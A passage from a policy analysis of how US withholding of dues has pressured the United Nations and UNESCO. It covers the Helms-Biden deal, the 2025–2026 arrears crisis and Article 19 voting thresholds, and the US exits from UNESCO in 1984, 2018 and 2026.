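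Holbrooke's team had told other governments throughout that they might get nothing unless they met every condition, and the wording of the law made this believable. If Congress had then held to that wording, the UN would have made large concessions and still gone without the money. The threat worked partly because Congress could relax it once the UN had met most of the demand, although nobody in New York could be certain beforehand that Congress would.

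The separate 1994 cap stayed in force, and Helms would not concede that the United States owed more than 25% of peacekeeping costs. The cap therefore created new arrears while the country was paying off old ones. Secretary of State Colin Powell warned that the new arrears would total about $77 million in that fiscal year alone.

### The peacekeeping rate that never reached 25%

Holbrooke told the committee that the rate would be "in the 25's" by 2004. In his written statement, he was more cautious and expected it to reach 25% by about 2006 or 2007. According to Schaefer, it fell below 26% in 2008 and 2009, rose to 28.57% in 2016 and stood at 26.95% in 2022. It is now 26.15%.

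Part of the explanation is that the Assembly wrote the two concessions differently. For the regular budget, it set a ceiling that does not change with other countries' incomes. That ceiling has held for a quarter of a century, and on the 2026 budget those three percentage points are worth about $104 million a year to the United States. The peacekeeping rate comes from a formula that gives poorer members discounts and divides the cost among the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the American rate depends on how much everyone else can pay.

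For some years Congress periodically overrode its cap to deal with the remaining gap. It stopped in 2017, and arrears began to grow again.

The old disputed debt also remained. Members never created the separate account that the law called for, and in 2022 the UN still counted more than $250 million in peacekeeping dues from the 1990s as unpaid. CBS News' *U.S. To Pay Up* (2001) reported that, by the UN's count, the United States would still owe $500 million after paying the full $926 million.

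### How much of the result came from withholding

Helms said almost every recent UN reform had come from Congress. Biden would have preferred to pay first and set conditions for the future, but he argued that nobody who wanted to pay unconditionally had gotten any money from Congress. Schaefer calls the law one of the most successful uses of financial leverage at the UN and wants Congress to use the same approach again.

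Their case is weak on management reform. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *US Arrears to the UN* (2000) notes that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had eliminated 1,000 posts by 1998, before the law existed, and had cut administrative costs from 38% of the budget to 25%. Earlier American pressure may have encouraged him. But Biden himself told the ambassadors at the January hearing that the UN would have made a number of the changes without the law.

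The case is much stronger on dues. Other governments had no reason of their own to pay more so that a prosperous United States could pay less, and Holbrooke said that many poorer members found the idea offensive. Clinton had asked for a lower peacekeeping rate in 1993 and got nothing, but in 2000 members accepted increases they had to defend to their own parliaments. It is hard to explain why they agreed without the $582 million they hoped to release.

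Unpaid dues alone did not get the United States a lower share of the budget, though. It owed between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion at the start of every year from 1996 to 1999, and its share of the regular budget stayed at 25%. The cut came after Congress had stated its terms, made a first payment and supported an ambassador who worked on little else for 17 months. In September 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained that the arrears made it harder to find allies for the reforms Congress wanted, because other members saw the United States making demands "while not paying any money". The debt gave Congress something to trade, but it mostly hindered American diplomats until there was a credible offer to pay.

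Other governments objected to the United States setting conditions on its payments, as well as to the cost. Sweden's foreign minister, Lena Hjelm-Wallén, told the Assembly that no member could set conditions for meeting its obligations under the Charter. She called for stricter use of Article 19 and suggested an emergency credit fund, which together would have reduced American leverage. Canada's ambassador, Robert Fowler, said the money belonged to taxpayers in other countries, many of them among the world's poorest. In the Senate debate, Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who voted for the bill, said refusing to pay had irritated allies and weakened American influence.

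These objections do not show that withholding failed, since the governments that complained about it also agreed to the new scales, but they suggest that the savings overstate the gain. Helms put the savings at $170 million a year or more once the deal took full effect. That figure leaves out the lost goodwill, which nobody has measured. Biden thought the goodwill had been recovered and that members were happier with the United States in 2001 than they had been for at least a decade, but he said so just after they had learned that the money was coming.

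### How the threat to its vote moved Washington

Article 19 also put pressure on the United States. In late 1998 the government paid about $198 million toward its regular dues to avoid losing its vote on January 1, 1999, which left its arrears only $26 million below the limit. The chairman of the House International Relations Committee asked GAO for its 1999 report because he feared the vote would be at risk again a year later. Congress and the White House reached their deal seven weeks before the January 1, 2000 deadline. Global Policy Forum credits a $51 million payment on December 21 with saving the vote, while CBS News credits the first $100 million paid under the new law.

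The Humanitarian Practice Network found that Congress was mainly concerned about losing influence and hardly discussed how the arrears affected the UN's work. That concern is striking because the United States risked losing one of 188 votes in the General Assembly, whose resolutions, outside budget matters, are mostly recommendations. The United States could also have gambled that the Assembly would back down, as it had for the Soviet Union in 1965, but it preferred to pay. By then members were routinely applying the loss-of-vote rule to small debtors, and 30 of them had no vote in May 1999.

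Article 19 put only limited pressure on the United States, however. To keep its vote, it had to pay about $153 million more than planned, roughly a tenth of its projected debt, and could then have owed almost $1.3 billion indefinitely. The UN's Committee on Contributions observed that many other members also regularly paid just enough to keep or regain their vote. Article 19 probably explains why the United States paid the first $100 million in December 1999, with no cut in dues attached, but it does not explain the $582 million, which Congress withheld until other members had agreed to pay more.

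Even that pressure depended heavily on chance. If peacekeeping had stayed as expensive as it was in 1994 and 1995, two years' US dues would have been $2.6 billion, and a debt of $1.435 billion would not have put the American vote at risk.

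## US conditions on UN dues and the cash shortage of 2025–2026

In 2000 the United States got lower UN dues after Congress named its terms and offered a definite sum in return. In 2025 it began withholding again, on a larger scale. It stopped most payments, let its debt pass $4 billion, and in April 2026 circulated a list of reforms it wanted before it paid more. The UN shrank, but most of the cuts came before the list, and in September the United States paid $725 million although several of the reforms had not happened.

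### How the debt grew after 2017

Congress stopped overriding its 25% cap on peacekeeping payments in 2017, which guaranteed some new debt every year. The amount is modest at current rates. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the gap between the cap and the US assessment of 26.15% is about $62 million. Late payments added to the problem, and the UN has had cash shortages since at least 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

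President Trump proposed lower UN funding in his first term, but Congress gave most UN bodies more than he asked for. In his second term he proposed ending most assessed contributions, and Congress took back some money it had already approved. US debt to the regular budget rose from $995 million in September 2024 to $1,495 million in September 2025, according to the UN (2025). The US share of all members' regular-budget debt rose from 66% to 80% over the same period.

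The February 2026 figures below are from Reuters' *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026), and the later ones are from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date in 2026 | Regular budget ($ billion) | Peacekeeping ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.59 |
| April 30 | 2.037 | 2.247 | 4.28 |
| September 30 | 1.31 | 2.95 | 4.26 |

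The September payment of $725 million accounts for the whole fall in the regular-budget debt after April, from $2.037 billion to the $1.312 billion that the UN said it was still owed. The peacekeeping debt rose, even though the United States had paid $102 million toward it a few days earlier, because the UN sent out new bills after its peacekeeping year began in July. The total debt was therefore almost the same in September as in April.

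The United States says it owes much less than the UN claims. It has also identified $153.4 million that it is withholding on policy grounds, including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The $153.4 million is less than 4% of what the UN says the United States owes. Apart from peacekeeping charges above the cap, the United States could pay most of the rest without giving up a stated principle, so it had a lot to offer in negotiations.

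### How unpaid dues drain the UN's cash

The UN cannot borrow from banks, so it needs reserves for when members pay late. UN controller Chandramouli Ramanathan told reporters on July 1, 2026 that its working capital originally covered 30 weeks of spending but now covers barely eight. By October 2025 the UN had borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund and expected to start drawing on its next reserve within weeks. After that, it would have only spare cash from closed tribunals, according to a UN account of a budget briefing.

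Managers cannot quickly cut salaries, which take about 70% of the regular budget, so they leave jobs empty and postpone purchases. In the fall of 2025 the UN was operating at 83% of its approved budget, Singapore's representative said in a debate summarized by the UN. In May 2026 it had enough cash to last until mid-August. Ramanathan stretched this to the end of August by blocking hiring and putting off anything not urgent. He told the Assembly's budget committee that ideally there would be no High-Level Week, the September gathering of world leaders, because members had not funded it.

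In peacekeeping, the countries that send soldiers bear much of the shortage. The UN failed to collect about $850 million for the year that ended in June 2026. It finished that year with about $220 million in cash, and had that much only because it had not reimbursed those countries for their troops. Missions had already lost nearly a quarter of their soldiers.

A roughly 75-year-old rule made each shortfall worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference against members' next bills, even if it had never received the money. Suppose members approve a budget of 100 but pay only 80. The UN spends 80, then takes the 20 it never received off the next year's bills. Even if every member pays in full that year, only 80 comes in, and the UN may underspend again and owe another credit. Until December 2025, the members that had caused the shortfall also got the discount.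 The Assembly then began applying their credits to their unpaid dues, but the UN still had to credit the other members with money it did not have.

On June 30, 2026, the Assembly began a four-year trial of a new rule, under which the UN returns unspent money to its members only when it has received that money. It records the remaining credits as a debt to members, to be paid when arrears come in. The UN would have had to return about $1.5 billion within a year under the old rule and now expects to return about $320 million, according to its summary of the committee meeting.

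Members that pay in full are in effect lending the UN the credits they are owed. In the bargaining model, this weakens the withholding state in the same way as a reserve fund, but it adds no penalty for withholding. Ramanathan said that apart from Article 19 there was "no other disincentive". The decision passed by consensus, so the United States accepted a change that reduced the harm from its own unpaid dues.

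### The order to leave 66 organizations

On January 7, 2026, Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, saying they worked against American interests. The order followed a review he had begun in February 2025. It covered 31 UN entities, including UN Women, the UN Conference on Trade and Development and the UN climate convention, and 35 organizations outside the UN.

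The order was a poor bargaining tool because it mostly gave the other members nothing to concede. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Schaefer (2026), formerly of the Heritage Foundation and now at the American Enterprise Institute, said the decisions were defensible but looked arbitrary because most lacked a stated rationale. He wanted the government to explain where each organization fell short and use that as a reform agenda. He also complained that the review had taken more than a year and covered only a quarter of the organizations the United States had funded in the past decade. The others did not know whether they would be paid or what they could do about it.

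The withdrawals may still have made a larger threat more believable. Schaefer quotes the UN analyst Richard Gowan, who wrote that Security Council members feared Trump might abandon the UN altogether if they did not cooperate.

### The April 2026 conditions

In late January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless members paid in full or changed the financial rules. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, then promised a "significant" down payment. The payment was $160 million, less than 5% of what the US owed. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said this was "obviously not in full", according to Reuters (2026).

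UN officials expected another payment in April, but it did not arrive. That month the United States circulated two diplomatic notes listing nine "quick-hit" reforms as conditions for releasing more money. The news organization Devex obtained the notes, and Reuters named five of the nine conditions from its report:

- an overhaul of the UN pension system
- an end to long-distance business-class travel for mid-level professionals and some senior staff
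- further cuts to the UN's senior ranks
- a 10% reduction in "long-standing, ineffective" peacekeeping missions
- a block on the tens of millions of dollars a year that China gives to a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office

In the notes, the United States offered less than Congress had in 1999, when the Helms-Biden law attached a dollar amount to each group of conditions. This time it said only that it would pay a "significant" portion of its dues in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had used the same word for its down payment, which turned out to be $160 million.

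Guterres would not bargain over the dues. His spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, repeated that they were "a treaty obligation". He also said Guterres was already leading a "pretty heavy" reform, and that much of it depended on decisions by member states.

Dujarric had a point about who could make the changes, because the Secretary-General cannot reorganize departments, and so remove many of their top jobs, without going through a planning committee and the General Assembly. The Assembly had asked for further proposals in 2028, which is late for a "quick-hit" reform. Guterres had already proposed a few cuts and mergers of senior posts, but members still had to approve them.

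The condition on China was awkward for a different reason. China is the second-largest contributor, and in July it still owed $428 million that the UN was counting on to get through the year. Refusing China's voluntary money to please the United States, which was not paying its own dues, could have damaged relations with both. It would also have shown China that a large contributor could control what other members gave by withholding its dues.

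Congress set its own conditions in its 2026 spending law. It held back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the secretary of state reported progress on matters such as audits and whistleblower protection. It also told the State Department to seek written agreements giving US auditors access to the financial records of every organization it funds. In June the department reported that no UN entity had signed one.

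### What the UN cut, and when

The largest cuts came before the April conditions. In March 2025, Guterres announced UN80, a program to make the UN more efficient, review its nearly 4,000 mandates and merge overlapping bodies. In October, he proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by $577 million (15%) and removing 2,681 posts (19%), according to the UN.

On December 30, the Assembly adopted a budget $270 million, or about 7%, below the 2025 budget. It approved about $200 million more than Guterres had asked for, although his proposed percentages are often given as the final result, including by the Congressional Research Service. The Assembly also abolished about 2,900 posts, slightly more than he had proposed, which Ramanathan later put at 21% of the workforce. Many of these posts were already vacant because the UN could not afford to fill them.

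The United States praised the smaller budget and said it expected more "ambitious and tangible reform proposals" for 2027 and 2028, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. Four months later it set its new conditions. Some members had hoped the December cuts would bring the money in. By the time the new conditions came, the UN had received $160 million toward its regular budget. Bargaining theory predicts that this would make those members warier of further concessions.

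Of the five conditions Reuters named, the peacekeeping cut has come closest to being met. On June 30 members approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, $550 million (9.7%) less than the year before. Excluding the effect of changes to missions' mandates, the reduction was about 14%. The US delegate welcomed the reduction and singled out the "long overdue" streamlining of the mission in Kosovo. But the UN had already been cutting its missions because it lacked cash, so the smaller budget partly reflected cuts made before the vote.

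The Congressional Research Service's September review of UN reform reported no change to pensions, business-class travel or the China fund. It still listed the pension fund among the administration's priorities.

### How much withholding achieved

Schaefer argues that withholding dues has been the most effective way to impose reform on a reluctant UN. He credits American pressure with the $270 million budget cut, which he calls the largest in the UN's history, and with the loss of 2,900 posts, tighter oversight of building projects, and a 15% cut in peacekeeping spending. He also thinks the United States must reward cooperation, and that it was right to pay the $160 million, as well as $684 million for peacekeeping after the Security Council renewed missions and backed a force to fight gangs in Haiti.

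The dates support a limited version of this argument. The UN adopted its budget in December, so the conditions the US set the following April cannot explain it. American pressure as a whole could explain it, because Guterres announced UN80 a month after Trump ordered a review of US membership in every international organization, and the US debt grew by half while Guterres was preparing his cuts. The UN says UN80 is meant to make it more cost-effective, not to solve particular financial problems. Even so, it seems very unlikely that Guterres would have proposed cutting almost a fifth of the posts if the UN had been receiving its dues.

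But a lack of cash can force a budget cut without any concession from members. An organization that receives 83% of its money has to spend less, whether or not its members accept the debtor's demands. The United States did want a smaller UN, so withholding dues gave it part of what it wanted without a bargain. Those cuts may not last if the money returns, and a reform written into the rules is more likely to survive. So far the United States has won nothing comparable to the lower ceiling on regular-budget dues that members accepted in 2000. Its share of the regular budget is still 22%, and the UN still bills it for more than the 25% of peacekeeping costs that US law allows it to pay.

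Other members also had reasons to support some of the cuts. Japan wanted stricter budgets, and China welcomed an effort to remove duplication. Members disagreed mainly about what to cut. More than 40 countries complained that human rights work was being cut too much, and China and some developing countries wanted to protect development work.

Schaefer's evidence from the Security Council is harder to tie to money. He lists the Council's decisions to end the UN force in Lebanon, support Morocco's plan for Western Sahara, and endorse Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza. The United States has a veto in the Council and can act without it, so it might have won these votes even if it had paid its dues in full.

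Schaefer and the UN largely agree on the law. Schaefer calls the assessed dues "obligatory payments", and his argument is about what withholding them can achieve. The UN's reply gives other governments a reason to reject any deal that rewards a member for paying what it already owes, but it does not show that withholding fails. PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that in October India's delegate told the budget committee that payment should be "full, timely and unconditional", and complained that one member owed more than 90% of the regular-budget arrears.

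### The US vote in January 2027

Under Article 19, the United States will lose its General Assembly vote on January 1, 2027, if its debt is at least as large as its dues for 2025 and 2026 combined. Its regular-budget dues were about $818 million for 2025 and $767 million for 2026. Schaefer puts the US peacekeeping bill at $1.41 billion a year, although the new budget has lowered it a little. The debt limit is therefore a little under $4.4 billion. On September 30 the debt was about $4.3 billion, including some $44 million for UN tribunals. Later peacekeeping bills this year should not change the margin, because they raise the limit as much as the debt.

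By these rough figures, the United States is within about $100 million of the limit, too close to tell which side it is on. The UN has the exact figures, and its deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, said after the September payment that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Without the money paid in September, the debt would have been about $5.1 billion, well over the limit.

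In the fall of 2025, former UN official Eugene Chen estimated that the United States would have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027 (*Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, on his blog casquebleu). He thought such a payment highly unlikely. The United States paid a total of $987 million in February and September.

The State Department had said it would release the $725 million only if the UN continued to reform and cut spending, a much looser test than the nine conditions, according to Dunyo IA's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026), which cites Reuters. Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026) reported that some Republicans in Congress objected that the payment did not fully address the administration's own complaints about the UN. The money arrived a week before world leaders met in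 New York, where Trump was due to speak. Washington gave no reason when Reuters asked in August, but the amount is at least as consistent with wanting to keep the US vote as with being satisfied with the reforms. Congress and the White House had made a similar choice in 1999.

Keeping its vote will cost the United States more in 2027. Each January the limit gains the dues for the year just ended and loses those from three years earlier, so a member already at the limit must pay about a full year's dues to stay there. The United States would have to pay about $2.2 billion during 2027, minus whatever small margin it has below the limit. That is more than twice what it paid in February and September 2026 combined, and it would still owe more than $4 billion. Chen expects the United States to lose its vote before Trump's term ends.

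## UNESCO: three US exits and the funding cut of 2011

The United States has never left the UN itself, but it withdrew from one UN agency, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), in 1984 and 2018. It rejoined both times and will leave again on December 31, 2026. In 2011 it stopped paying its UNESCO dues while still a member, because American law required it to. Most of the threats described so far ended in a payment or a compromise, but at UNESCO the United States left and stopped paying. The case is therefore better evidence of how other members respond once the money is gone.

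UNESCO, based in Paris, keeps the World Heritage List, runs education programs and coordinates tsunami warnings. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years to set the budget. A 58-member Executive Board supervises the work between sessions.

### Notice dates and exit dates

Under UNESCO's constitution, a member leaves on December 31 of the year after it gives written notice, and it must keep paying until then. The waiting period therefore lasts from one year to almost two.

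| Notice | Exit takes effect | Return | Share of regular budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 28, 1983 | December 31, 1984 | October 1, 2003 | About 25% |
| October 12, 2017 | December 31, 2018 | July 2023 | None, because US payments had stopped in 2011 |
| July 22, 2025 | December 31, 2026 | – | About 22% |

Many accounts give the date of the notice as the date of the exit, although a member can still change its mind during the waiting period between them. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) says the United States left in 1983, and *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (UN News, 2025) puts the second exit in 2017. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service no longer counted the United States as a member, although the State Department had said the country would remain a full member until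 the end of the year, according to *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (Axios, 2025).

### A concession in 1976

Congress first withheld money from UNESCO in 1974, after the General Conference passed three resolutions condemning Israel. Congress barred payments until the president certified that UNESCO was keeping to its educational, scientific and cultural aims and had taken steps to correct its political actions. *UNESCO Membership* (Bite and McHugh, 2003), a history written for Congress, reports that UNESCO got no US money for the next two years. In 1976 Congress provided $3.5 million, the minimum needed to keep the US vote.

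That year the General Conference let Israel join UNESCO's European group, which ended its isolation there. Two resolutions condemning Israel remained in force, but President Ford certified that UNESCO had done enough, and by 1978 Congress had funded the unpaid dues. The other members could meet this demand easily, and the president could accept a partial concession.

### The exit of 1984

The Reagan administration gave notice in December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO. It complained that the organization had become politicized, was hostile to free markets and a free press, and spent too much. Many American critics also blamed the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, for poor management and hostility to the United States.

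The quarrel over the press had begun in the 1970s, when developing countries objected that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news. One draft declaration would have made governments responsible for what their media did abroad. Western delegates saw it as a threat to press freedom, and in 1982 Congress barred payments to UNESCO if it tried to license journalists or impose codes of conduct on them. UNESCO never did either, perhaps partly because of the law, though Western opposition might have been enough without it.

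The sum in dispute was small compared with the rhetoric about it. The United States and five allies wanted a two-year budget of $360.6 million for 1984–85. The General Conference approved $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with only the United States against. The US share of the difference was about $3.5 million, so being outvoted probably mattered more to the United States than the cost. A year earlier, members had approved real growth in spending even though the countries that opposed it or abstained paid 85% of the dues.

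During the waiting period, M'Bow offered to let an American subordinate fill some staff posts. The Executive Board set up a committee on reform and recommended a budget with zero real growth for 1986–87. The withdrawal notice probably caused that recommendation, since members had twice outvoted the United States on spending.

American officials said the changes fell short because the budget resolution still allowed 2% growth, programs they disliked had survived, and nobody was assigned to carry out the committee's proposals. They had also asked for protections for Western governments, which the other members could outvote, but got none. A panel appointed by the State Department found some concrete steps but no substantial change. The department refused to postpone the exit by a year, so UNESCO lost US funding despite the changes it had begun.

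Britain gave notice on December 5, 1984, and left a year after the United States. It listed nine areas in which further reform could persuade it to stay, which gave UNESCO a clearer target than the American complaints had. Britain rejoined in 1997.

The United States could leave UNESCO, but its alternative to membership was worse than officials had suggested. The State Department planned to spend the $47 million a year it saved on similar work through 18 other agencies. But the National Academy of Sciences, which it had asked to study alternatives, found no single replacement for UNESCO's scientific programs and feared that the work would become fragmented. American scientific and educational groups later complained that the substitutes received too little money.

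### Nineteen years outside

M'Bow left in 1987. His successor, Federico Mayor, set out to reform UNESCO's management, and in 1993 congressional auditors found that its leaders and members were committed to the effort. That June, the State Department recommended rejoining. President Clinton told Mayor in 1995 that UNESCO had made great progress but the United States could not afford the dues.

Koichiro Matsuura, who took over in 1999, went further. He abolished half of UNESCO's divisions and half of its senior posts, cut the staff by a quarter and held the budget flat. He also said UNESCO must become universal again, which in practice meant bringing the United States back.

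President George W. Bush announced the return in September 2002, in a speech to the UN General Assembly seeking support against Iraq. He credited these reforms, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider winning that support a second motive. The timing supports their view. The State Department had thought UNESCO ready for a US return nine years earlier, while the Senate Appropriations Committee still did not consider it reformed in 2003 and tried to remove the money for dues.

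The end of the Cold War had also settled much of the original dispute. In 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted his country's responsibility for an "exaggerated ideological approach" at UNESCO. By 2001 even Schaefer, who opposed rejoining and still thought membership was not worth its price, wrote that UNESCO had moved much closer to American positions during the US absence.

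### The vote to admit Palestine

The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014) describes the two US laws that led to the next crisis. A 1990 law bars US funding for any UN agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) the same standing as member states. A 1994 law bars US funding for any UN agency that admits as a state a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

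The PLO had applied to join UNESCO in April 1989, before either law, and members put off a decision for 22 years. On October 31, 2011, the General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States had warned members that admitting Palestine would cut off US funding. Before the vote, the Obama administration had tried and failed to get Congress to relax the 1994 law, according to a timeline published by the radio station WHBL.

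The United States stopped paying at once, which left UNESCO $72 million short by the end of the year. Its budget for 2012–13 fell 29%, from $653 million to $465 million. The cut was larger than the 22% share the United States was supposed to pay, probably because UNESCO also had to make up the 2011 shortfall and Israel had stopped paying too.

Irina Bokova, the Director-General, cut staff travel by 73% and spending on consultants by 70%. At the end of 2012, 311 of the 1,854 regular-budget posts were vacant. She also set up an emergency fund, which had raised $75.1 million by late 2013, slightly less than one year of US dues. Bokova said in 2013 that UNESCO had balanced its books but no longer had the resources for its broad mission.

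UNESCO takes away a member's General Conference vote when its debt exceeds its total dues for the current year and the previous one. The United States lost its vote in November 2013 but kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board. It was still on the board in October 2017, when it owed more than $550 million. The debt eventually reached $619 million.

### Why the threat was believable but hard to use

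The ban was highly credible because it was written into a law that other governments could read, and no American official had to decide to carry it out. The president could not waive it, and Congress refused his requests for a waiver in its 2013 and 2014 budgets.

Members voted to admit Palestine anyway, partly because the cost to each of them was small. If UNESCO charged its smallest members 0.001% of the budget, as the UN does, each of them owed about $3,300 a year, and covering its share of the lost US contribution would have cost about $900 more. Members could also let UNESCO shrink instead, and they largely did.

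After the vote, the ban left almost nothing to negotiate. UNESCO could recover the money only if it reversed Palestine's admission or Congress changed the law. The president could not restore part of the dues in exchange for better management or a smaller budget. In earlier disputes, by contrast, Ford was able to settle for less than full compliance in 1976, and the Senate rewrote its own condition on UN peacekeeping dues in 2001.

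The ban also covered voluntary contributions, so it cut off US funding for work that the United States supported. US officials worried about the effect on tsunami warnings, Holocaust education, and schooling for women and girls. Critics of UNESCO replied that other countries' donations paid for most of these programs. Japan, for example, financed literacy classes for Afghan soldiers. But the UNESCO offices that managed the classes depended on the regular budget, which the United States had stopped funding.

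Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the UN, told a House subcommittee in March 2012 that the laws were meant to deter but no longer did. She wanted the US to pay UNESCO and persuade its members from within. Opponents of a waiver argued that if Congress paid UNESCO, Palestine would have a "green light" to apply to other UN agencies.

Both arguments have some merit. The money no longer gave the United States any influence over UNESCO's decision, but paying it would have weakened the warning to other agencies. The effect of that warning is harder to judge. Some experts credit the laws with helping to keep Palestine from full UN membership, but the United States can also block that with its Security Council veto.

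### The exit of 2018

The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in October 2017. It cited a need for fundamental reform, continuing bias against Israel and "mounting arrears", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. Three months earlier, UNESCO had put the Old City of Hebron on the World Heritage List and associated it with Palestine. The US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, called that an "affront to history".

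The United States had paid UNESCO nothing for years, so this exit cost the organization no money, and the threat to leave put little financial pressure on it. Leaving stopped the American debt from growing by about $80 million a year. The funding ban was meant to pressure UNESCO, but by 2017 the resulting debt had become one of Washington's reasons to leave.

### China and the return of 2023

Palestine was still a member when the United States rejoined UNESCO. In December 2022 Congress allowed payments to UNESCO if they would help "counter Chinese influence" or promote other national interests, according to JURIST's *US to rejoin UNESCO 5 years after leaving over Palestine membership* (2023). The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that China had raised its contributions to around $65 million. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that UNESCO was writing standards for artificial intelligence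 and that the United States wanted to be involved.

UNESCO's members voted 132 to 10 on June 30, 2023, to readmit the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UNESCO votes to readmit the U.S* (2023). China, Russia and Palestine were among the ten that voted against. "We're not sure how many more times we're expected to welcome them back," a North Korean speaker said, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

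The United States agreed to pay 22% of the regular budget again and to repay the $619 million it owed. The Biden administration asked Congress for $150 million for 2024 and planned similar requests until it had cleared the debt, VOA reported. About $75 million of each request would have covered annual dues, so clearing the debt would have taken roughly eight years, but the United States gave notice of withdrawal again after two years.

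The Biden administration also said that UNESCO had modernized its management and reduced political tensions. Audrey Azoulay, who had succeeded Bokova, cited the calmer politics as one reason for the return. These changes probably made the decision easier to defend, but they do not explain why Congress lifted a ban that had nothing to do with management. Congress named China in the law. The United States had found that leaving gave a rival more influence, and it accepted Palestine's membership and a large bill to rejoin.

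### The notice of July 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership. In a July 22 statement, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and focusing too much on the UN's development goals. She also objected to the admission of Palestine, which the United States had accepted when it rejoined in 2023. The review found a pro-China bias as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department pulls UNESCO membership*. Concern about China, which helped justify leaving, had also been a reason to rejoin.

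Azoulay denied that UNESCO was anti-Israel and pointed to its work on Holocaust education. She said UNESCO had expected the decision and prepared for it. According to UN News, the United States by then provided 8% of UNESCO's budget, and voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes these preparations as protection against "America risk".

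The 8% is the US share of all UNESCO's money, including voluntary contributions. It is not comparable with the 22% usually quoted for 2011, which is the US share of assessed contributions and has not changed. Voluntary contributions first exceeded assessed ones in 2012. Before then, assessed contributions made up more than half of UNESCO's income, so the US share of the total was between 11% and 22%. UNESCO has become less dependent on the United States, but by less than a fall from 22% to 8% would suggest.

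The regular budget, which pays for most of the permanent staff and core work, is still exposed to withdrawals. In November 2025 the General Conference set a budget of $610 million for 2026–27, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027 (43 C/5 Rev.)* (2026). UNESCO will bill its members $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027, a 22% drop that reflects the departure of the United States and one other member. The remaining members accepted a smaller budget rather than pay more to fill the gap.

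UNESCO also prepared a spending plan of $534.6 million in case the two departing members did not pay their dues for 2026. The threat of losing its vote for nonpayment gives a state that is about to leave little reason to pay. In 1984 UNESCO argued with the United States over its final contribution and accepted $25.4 million, about half a normal year's dues. To soften the latest cut, members approved a one-time supplement of $31 million, including $8 million that the departing states had paid into UNESCO's cash reserve.

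A modest cut to an organization's total income can mean much deeper cuts to particular programs. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the part of UNESCO that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings, would lose 23% of its regular funding under the lower spending plan. Because it planned to keep all its staff posts, the money for everything else would fall by 57%, from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. A quarter of those posts were vacant in early 2026 while it waited for a budget, according to its *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

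Relying more on voluntary money also carries risks. The Joint Inspection Unit's *JIU Issues Review of Management and Administration in UNESCO* (2026), from the UN's internal inspectors, describes voluntary contributions as central to keeping UNESCO running but still finds the organization vulnerable to outside shocks. It also reports that staff engagement fell from 70% in 2021 to 50% in 2024, before the latest US withdrawal notice.

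### Which reforms came from the exits

The 1984 exit is the most likely of the three to have changed UNESCO's management. The Executive Board moved toward a flat budget within months of the US notice of withdrawal, and UNESCO then spent years under two leaders who wanted the United States back. But the changes took so long that new leaders and the end of the Cold War may have mattered as much as the lost money.

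The case that the 2011 funding cut led to reform is weaker. UNESCO had completed 70 of 87 planned reforms by September 2013, but most of that plan grew out of an independent evaluation published in August 2010, more than a year before the United States stopped paying. The cut did force UNESCO to save money, but some critics complained that UNESCO mainly responded by looking for new donors instead of changing how it worked.

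Finding new donors was still a significant change, and the United States had not asked for it. Azoulay's efforts after 2018 made UNESCO better able to survive without American money, which reduced the leverage of any later threat. The French Foreign Ministry credits her reforms with a stronger consensus among members (*United Nations*, 2025). That may have helped ease the disputes over Israel, though the United States had left and can hardly claim all the credit for what the remaining members worked out.

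Members are now discussing another reform plan, UNESCO80, and the latest US notice of withdrawal added to the pressure for it. At the Executive Board's fall 2025 meeting, Britain, Argentina and the African members all supported a zero-growth budget, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board*. But UNESCO80 also follows Guterres's UN80 program, which began four months before the United States gave notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude from their wider research that an exit rarely brings deep reform by itself. None of the US exits reversed UNESCO's admission of Palestine, the decision Washington has objected to most since 2011.

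## WHO: the US withdrawals of 2020 and 2025

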